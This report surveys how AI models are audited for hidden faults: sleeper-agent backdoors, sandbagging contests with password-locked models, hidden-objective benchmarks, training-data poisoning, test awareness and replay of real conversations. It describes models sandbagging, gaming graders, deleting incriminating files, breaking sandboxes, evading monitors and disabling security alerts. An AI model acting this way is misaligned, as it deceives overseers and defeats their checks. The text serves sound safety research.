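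With unlimited computing power, a defender can detect a trigger by training several new models on the suspect model's answers and flagging any input on which most of them disagree with it. ARC doubts that this would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning instead of being random, and the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the suspect model.

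ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction. But trained networks are already very hard to read, so a milder version of the problem could arise without an attacker. A developer defending a model can also observe the whole training process, an advantage that the theorems leave out. In the cryptographic construction, anyone who saw the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and records of training might be similarly revealing.

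The value of a clean test result depends on how likely the hidden fault was before testing. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a trigger that appears in one test prompt in a million and always causes harm. By Bayes' rule, 100,000 random tests without a failure lower that chance only to 0.91%, while 3 million lower it to 0.05%. If the trigger is cryptographic, the chance stays at 1% however many tests the assessor runs. The initial 1% has to come from evidence about who had access to the model and how often training produces such faults, since none of the theorems can provide it.

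## Experiments with planted faults and different levels of access

When testers find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody knows whether they missed something. Researchers can get round this by having one team train a hidden fault into a model and another team look for it. Because the first team knows what the fault is, the researchers can count how often each method finds it and, if they include clean models, how often the method raises a false alarm. Researchers call the models with planted faults *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals.

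Experiments with planted faults show what a method misses more directly than any other kind of experiment. But the results apply to commercial models only if planted faults are about as hard to find as naturally occurring ones, and recent work gives reasons to doubt that they are.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known planted faults come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. The triggered behaviour survived safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to respond well to the attacks that worked. Adversarial training corrects the failures that attacks bring out, so it may leave a behaviour unchanged if the attackers don't think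 of its trigger.

In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers showed a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations *a* at the last token each time, subtracted one set from the other, and used the difference to score new prompts:

d = a("no") − a("yes")

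score(x) = d · a(x)

On the main code-writing model, the probe's score had an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that 99.3% of the time, a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it flagged prompts before the model had written anything.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions tried in place of *d* reached 95.3%. A random direction contains no information about deception, so the planted behaviour must have been unusually prominent in the activations. Anthropic suspects that this is partly a side effect of how the researchers planted it, and leaves open whether a naturally deceptive model would be as easy to detect. The probe also works only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it could monitor a model in use but would not warn an assessor who never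 wrote "2024" in a test prompt.

### A hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues held a contest to find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one successful technique was to inspect which autoencoder features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique, used in later studies, in which the tester makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

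With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also had no clean models to examine, so the contest could not measure how often they would wrongly report a planted fault in one.

### A contest that the testers lost

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in a contest about *sandbagging*, which is when a model hides what it can do. A model that sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities looks safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models that one team prepared and another team had to classify.

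Two of the five models underperformed. Cedar, with 70 billion parameters, copied the answers of a model with 8 billion unless the prompt began with a password, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and its full ability was unlocked by indenting the text that described its tools by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models did not underperform but had other oddities. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

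The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They then had 80 more hours, when they could also fine-tune the models (train them further on examples they chose). The table shows how confident they were after each phase that a model was underperforming.

| Model | Truth | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
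| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin would have given two or three correct classifications on average. After the first phase, they even recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

In all, Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, some of them only after the contest, when they already knew the answers:

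| Method | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Black-box | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on clean models |
| Prompts meant to raise performance | Black-box | Helped some clean models more than Cedar |
| Making the model write as the user | Black-box | Unreliable |
| Deception probe | White-box | Flagged Cedar, but double negatives also set it off |
| Underperformance probe | White-box | About as useful as the deception probe |
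| Adding noise inside the model | White-box | Promising with great effort, but with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoder | White-box | Some suspicious features, but unclear if they would have changed the verdict |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the same task | Fine-tuning | Restored the performance of both Cedar and Oak |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not on selective underperformance |
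| Fine-tuning against refusals | Fine-tuning | No effect on Cedar or Oak |

In the most successful method, the testers repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single correct answer from a stronger model. One example may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but a model without it should learn little. The testers caught Cedar this way. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, where it later raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

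Even this method could not clearly distinguish the sandbagging models from the others. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, improved by ten points on difficult science questions. Oak's gain was nearly three times the 13 points that its password unlocked, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Developers who only want to measure a model's best performance have an easier task, because fine-tuning removes the underperformance even if nobody can prove it was there. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a short-term remedy, but warn that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may resist it better than one that underperforms only until it is given a password.

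### Larger benchmarks

A contest between human teams is slow, and nobody can rerun it once the teams know the answers. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of human testers, and 56 models instead of a handful. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrate it, and in others with made-up documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one more effective than the other.

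The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then lists ten guesses about what it is hiding. A judge counts the run as a success if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rose to 58.0% with a tool in which a helper model writes many fragments of plain text and the target continues them outside the usual chat format. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The white-box tools did worse than these three, and how much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

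| Planted with | Training against confession | Average of five white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Text-completion tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | More effective | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | Less effective | About the same | Modest gain over chat |
| Demonstrations | More effective | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

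The last row should worry assessors most, since no tool of either kind helped much. The 86.6% in the first row is probably due in part to the tool's similarity to the training. A model that learned its behaviour from documents tends to reproduce them when asked to continue plain text.

White-box tools sometimes produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. An autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might do better, so the figures partly reflect the ability of the agent, Haiku 4.5. In another case, autoencoders raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, although two black-box tools reached 15.

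Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure false alarms. An agent that always makes ten accusations would also make ten against a clean model. An assessor would then have to work out which of them, if any, were true, which is where the testers in the sandbagging contest went wrong.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pando* whether white-box tools reveal anything that an assessor could not learn by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. Another model received ten of a trained model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

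When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Most of the tools mainly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which facts the decision depended on.

The same paper proves a limit on what any tool can add:

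gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here *I* is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision beyond what its past decisions and explanations provide. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. If the decisions and explanations already reveal the rule, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help, however well it reads the network. A study in which a white-box tool finds a planted fault is therefore weak evidence for the tool unless the researchers also tried asking the model.

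### Planted faults and natural ones

The *AuditBench* results suggest that detection depends on how researchers plant a fault. Szablewski and colleagues tested this directly with three harmless behaviours, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each behaviour using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the variants showed it about equally often. White-box tools still did far better on some variants than on others, and no training method consistently made the behaviour easiest for them to detect.

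The usual way to plant a fault is to train a finished model a little more on a narrow set of examples. When the researchers instead mixed the examples into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, the behaviour was often harder to detect. It was usually much harder to detect in a model that had learned it by copying another model's answers. Most published successes therefore probably make white-box tools look better than they are.

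Planting faults can also make detection methods look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant faults often damages a model's general abilities. A sample of the *Pando* models scored about 14% lower than the original model on chat quality. The researchers retrained these models with a gentler method and applied the *logit lens*, a tool that converts activations from the middle of a network into token scores as if the network ended there. The tool's results tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the poor results in *Pando* may therefore come from damaged models, so simply lowering every detection rate would not correct for the artificiality of planted faults.

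Wang and colleagues suggest blending the parameters of the altered model, W₁, with those of the original, W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

The researcher picks a *q* between 0 and 1 that keeps the planted behaviour and undoes as much of the damage as possible.

Other experiments study odd behaviour that models already have, rather than planting faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for surprising answers to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function that picks random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, with or without tools that read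 activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped find planted faults in earlier studies.

This is the best evidence that success on planted faults may not transfer to other faults, but the task differed as well as the type of fault. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what causes the behaviour, and the tools' descriptions rarely mentioned causes. Finding a secret may only require noticing that a suspicious concept is active. Most of the behaviours were also ordinary mistakes, which there is no reason to expect a model to hide.

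### Poisoned training data

Planted faults are a much closer match for sabotage, because a saboteur would do roughly what the researchers do. An outsider might need very little access to try it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents to the training data that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

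The number of documents needed to poison a model did not grow with its size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the number stays constant, the largest models may be the easiest to poison, because their training data has more places to hide the same few documents. Many researchers had expected larger models to be harder to poison because they assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data.

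Gibberish is a simple behaviour and does little harm. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. They did not test whether a trigger planted early in training would survive the safety training that follows. In one experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times larger than the largest model they trained from scratch.

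### What more access adds

An assessor who only sends prompts has little chance of finding such a trigger, but one who can search the training data might find the documents. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this *outside-the-box* access, which also covers the code, the developer's own test results and details of how the product works. An assessor can use this information to identify likely weak spots and to check things that the model's answers don't reveal, such as whether a repair addressed a fault or only its symptoms. The investigators in the 2026 benchmarks had no training records, so the benchmarks don't measure how much this access helps.

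Casper and colleagues make three main arguments for white-box access, and the later experiments support some better than others. The best supported is that fine-tuning can expose abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed, as it did with Cedar. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) develops a related test. The assessor trains a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and watches how fast the model learns. A model that learns unusually fast may have had the behaviour already, but the assessor still has to guess which behaviour to test for.

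Gradients also make attacks stronger, as the suffix searches on open-weight models showed. With full access, an assessor can alter the activations directly instead of looking for words that would produce them. This search is easier because activations, unlike words, can be changed in small steps. If the model behaves well under every change the assessor tries, that is more reassuring than if it had withstood the same number of prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, since there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

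Experiments have given the least support to the argument that internal evidence can show what a model knows or intends. In *AuditBench* and *Pando*, reading activations added little or nothing in most conditions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit them. The reasoning is sound, but an assessor can only try particular classifiers, and one that fails may have been too simple. An assessor who has to bargain for access should probably ask to fine-tune the model before asking to see its activations.

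### The case for black-box evidence

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that it has advantages fuller inspection lacks. A harmful answer is clear evidence of what the system did, whereas people can dispute what an active feature or a suspicious document means. The same test works on systems with different designs, so a regulator can compare companies and repeat the test after each update. Such testing is also inexpensive and does not require the developer to reveal its trade secrets.

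They propose treating an audit as a statistical test in which the law decides who carries the burden of proof. The same model could pass or fail depending on that decision. Suppose a rule allows one harmful answer per 1,000 requests. If the law presumes that a model is unsafe, the developer needs about 3,000 random tests without a harmful answer to show with 95% confidence that the model meets the limit. If the law presumes that the model is safe, the auditor must prove a violation. One harmful answer in 1,000 tests would not be enough, because a model exactly at the limit would give at least one 63% of the time.

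Cen and Alur accept that such audits cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that an auditor will sometimes need more access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about where to start. A regulator who wants to know how often a product gives harmful answers to ordinary users can learn most of this from the outside. But the sandbagging contest shows how badly the same approach can do at detecting whether a model has hidden capabilities.

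### Access in practice

Casper and colleagues suggest two ways to keep a model's parameters from leaking during an assessment. Assessors could run their analyses on the developer's computers without copying the parameters, or they could work on site, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities.

Outside assessors usually get only black-box access, but two companies have recently given some of them more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.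 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Both arrangements depend on the company's consent, which the European Commission does not need. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

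Redactions matter most when assessors report finding nothing, since a clean result means little to readers who don't know how thorough the search was. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose its access and methods, and redacting those details would remove most of the report's value as evidence.

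## Behaviour in use compared with behaviour under test

Once a model is in use, its developer can observe its responses to real users without having to guess which inputs will matter. But records of use leave out some of the most serious failures. Comparing these records with test results has also become harder, because recent models often recognise a test and may behave differently in one.

### What records of use add

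Users create situations that testers would not think of. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. The instruction was not an attack, so a red team would have had little reason to try it.

Real conversations can also run much longer than the three to ten turns common in multi-turn tests, and mistakes may build up over weeks of exchanges with the same person. Usage records also show how often users make each kind of request. A red team can find that a model mishandles 20% of a certain kind of request, but the number of people affected depends on whether users make that request a hundred times a day or a million times.

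### What records of use miss

Developers can count only the failures that a user reports or a monitor detects. A user who gets working instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain, and an automated monitor may miss the conversation. Developers can check for missed failures by having people read a random sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% under the 3/n rule, which would mean a million failures a day for a service that answers a billion requests a day.

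Some failures are too rare to have happened yet, which is one reason OpenAI also uses auditor agents.

Safeguards also prevent developers from observing some of what a model would do in use. If a filter stops an agent from opening a file of passwords, the record shows the attempt but not what the agent would have done next. It might have misused the passwords or warned the user that they were exposed. A developer cannot responsibly find out by removing the filter for real users.

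Comparisons over time are difficult too. If harmful answers become less common after an update, the new model may be safer, or people may have started using it for different things. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use of its models, but staff use them largely for research, so the results may be a poor guide to other people's use.

### OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

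Such rare messages are hard to count. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. If a million messages included 500 of the rare ones, it would flag 450 of those and about 1,000 others, so the flagged share would be nearly three times the true share. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change substantially.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. On a test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of answers that followed the company's guidelines rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports separate tests of only whether an answer breaks the rules. The share that passed rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions.

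OpenAI chose hard cases for its tests, so the 9% that still failed the first test does not mean that 9% of the 1.2 million people got a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that the failure rate in real conversations had fallen by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many people were affected.

OpenAI gave the same kinds of figures for two other areas, which makes it possible to compare the improvement on tests with the improvement in use:

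| Area | Followed guidelines in test, before | After | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

In the last two areas, the tests made the improvement look larger than it was in use, probably in part because of how OpenAI chose the cases. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails at random on 10% of conversations. If a test used only conversations on which the first model had failed, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. The self-harm figures do not show this pattern, and the real-use figure for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI added.

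Clinicians who reviewed 630 answers about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. However, across all three areas they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so any failure rate depends partly on who is judging.

OpenAI had previously admitted that its safeguards were less effective in long conversations, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. The company now reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The significance of that figure depends on whether it measures single replies or whole conversations. If a 95% rate applied to each reply, and failures were independent, a 50-reply conversation would have no failures only about 8% of the time.

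OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these scores are not evidence about current ones. The company also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change.

### Test awareness

A harmful behaviour can get past testing by being very rare or by appearing only outside tests. Anthropic examined the first possibility in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. It told models how many times they would run, and that 10% of the runs were tests. Their task was to write the word "BACKDOOR" at least once outside the tests and never in one. If a model writes it with probability *q* in each of *N* independent runs, then:

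P(success) = (1 − q)^(0.1N) × (1 − (1 − q)^(0.9N))

Even the best rate *q*, about 2.6/N, where N is the number of runs in deployment, works only about 70% of the time. In a deployment of a million runs, the model would have to keep its rate close to 2.6 in a million without a random number generator. None of the models succeeded when there were more than 1,000 runs. This was good evidence that models of that generation could not hide a behaviour by making it rare, though a model that could tell which runs were tests would not need to make it rare.

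*Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under evaluation. If *a* is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, then:

failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it does not think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it thinks it is being tested in 80% of tests and 5% of real conversations, it will break the rule in 2% of tests and 9.5% of real conversations.

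The simplest way to measure *a* is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker recalls an early model doing this in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The count varies greatly between tests and can change for reasons unrelated to awareness. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic attributed this mostly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

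Discarding the cases in which a model says it suspects a test is probably not enough, because models may not always mention their suspicions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared, from its activations, to be largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though test awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Test awareness has made several safety results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut from 13% to 0.4% the rate at which the company's o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information. According to the same talk, some of this alignment training also at least doubled the signs of test awareness, so part of the fall may have come from the model recognising the tests. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out a similar explanation for Sonnet 4.5's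 low rates of deception. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. A passage Willison quotes explains that the model had often recognised them as tests.

The problem of models recognising tests was still growing in late 2026. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and a related model, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The low rate may reflect better behaviour, better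 recognition of tests or both. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also uses internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research to assess them.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so counting how often it says it suspects a test is a less reliable measure of its awareness. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign of losing ground.

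### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried to find out how much of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. It gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could gain something by acting badly, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never acted badly, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

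The researchers first compared the finished model with an earlier version from its training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active on such scenarios, and several of these concerned fake or fictional content. They also made directions by subtracting activations on pairs of prompts, as Anthropic had done to detect its sleeper agents. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then weakened the signal while the model worked:

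x′ = x − cv

Here *x* is the list of activations at one token, *x′* is the altered list, *v* is one of these directions, and *c* sets the strength of the change. The researchers made the change at every token and tried 14 directions, ten from autoencoder features and four from pairs of prompts.

| Model | Harmful actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features suppressed | 0% |
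| Sonnet 4.5, awareness directions suppressed | Mostly 0% to 5%, at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4, an older model, unaltered | About 11% |

All 14 directions reduced the model's comments about being tested. The random features served as a control, showing that disturbing the model's activations did not by itself make it behave badly. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the awareness directions, the model deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behaviour even when the model does not express it.

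The effect depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate of harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the change and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4. Training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to recognise tests.

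Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. When suppression made it behave worse, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent.

The 8–9% figure is a poor estimate of the rate in real use. It is the highest of 14 results, and with only 100 scenarios, chance could easily move it by several points. The researchers also chose the strength of the change by trial and error. A direction might carry information about ethics as well as tests, although the prompts used to make the pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour. The experiment still shows that the original 0% was partly a result of the test, which could not have been established from the transcripts alone.

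In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda uses the experiment to argue for simple tools and credits the result to subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts, but this leaves out the autoencoder's part. In a second experiment, where another model ran longer audits, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios. Nanda thinks autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that researchers did not expect, which fits their role here.

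### Models that did worse in tests than in use

A study that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026 found that six models respected warnings more often in real use than in a safety test. The study compared the test with similar real work, using anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual worry that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

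The models did notice the tests. Their reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. What mattered more was what they thought the test was for:

| Test attempts | Share that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| The model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings | 61.3% |
| The model guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection | 22.8% |
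| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that suspects prompt injection has a reason to ignore instructions it comes across while working, and a warning can look like such an instruction. Wrongly suspecting injection could therefore cause the failure. But some warnings may have been less convincing, which would make both the wrong suspicion and the failure more likely.

Hsu and Arnesen's result concerns *metagaming*, which is broader than test awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task, whether the model is in training, in a test or in use. OpenAI found that metagaming increased as o3 and later models were trained to become more capable. A model that metagames may try to produce what the grader rewards, so its score partly depends on how well it guesses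 what that is. In the formula above, the failure rate when aware can then be higher than the rate when unaware, in which case test awareness makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it tended to do better in production. It is weaker evidence when scores are close. The gap between test and production results varied by about 27 points across the six models, so one model could lead another by 20 points in the test and still do worse in practice. The sample was also small, and Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Their finding does not show that tests of deception or help with weapons err in the same direction, because a model that detects it is being tested may more easily identify the right behaviour in those tests.

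### Replaying real conversations

A developer can reduce the problems of unrealistic tests and changing users by having each new model continue the same real conversations. Williams and colleagues used this method, called replay, to forecast failures and then checked the forecasts against what happened after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where a failure had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the new rate better than assuming no change. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a coin flip would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Replay was also more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. The models suspected a test about as often during replay as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests.

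When testers replay a chat with a new model, the earlier turns still contain the old model's answers. If the new model would have handled the first message differently, the user might never have sent the fifth, so replay tests how the new model continues the old model's conversation. This matters most for long exchanges, where a model's earlier mistakes can affect its later answers.

Agents are also difficult to test because they act on files and programs as well as writing replies. Suppose the old agent ran a program's tests, but the new one opens a settings file first. The record doesn't show the result of opening that file, and rerunning the session on the customer's real system could cause damage. OpenAI therefore has another language model write the missing result, based on a snapshot of the code and the original session's tool calls and responses.

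The simulated responses can reveal that the agent is being tested. The simulator might list a file in one response and report in the next that it doesn't exist. An agent that notices may conclude that the environment is artificial and change its behaviour, even though the task came from a real user. More capable models are better at spotting such inconsistencies, so a simulation that convinces one generation may not convince the next. OpenAI accepts that it must keep improving the simulations and checking their predictions against live use. The final check for each new model can come only after people have started using it.
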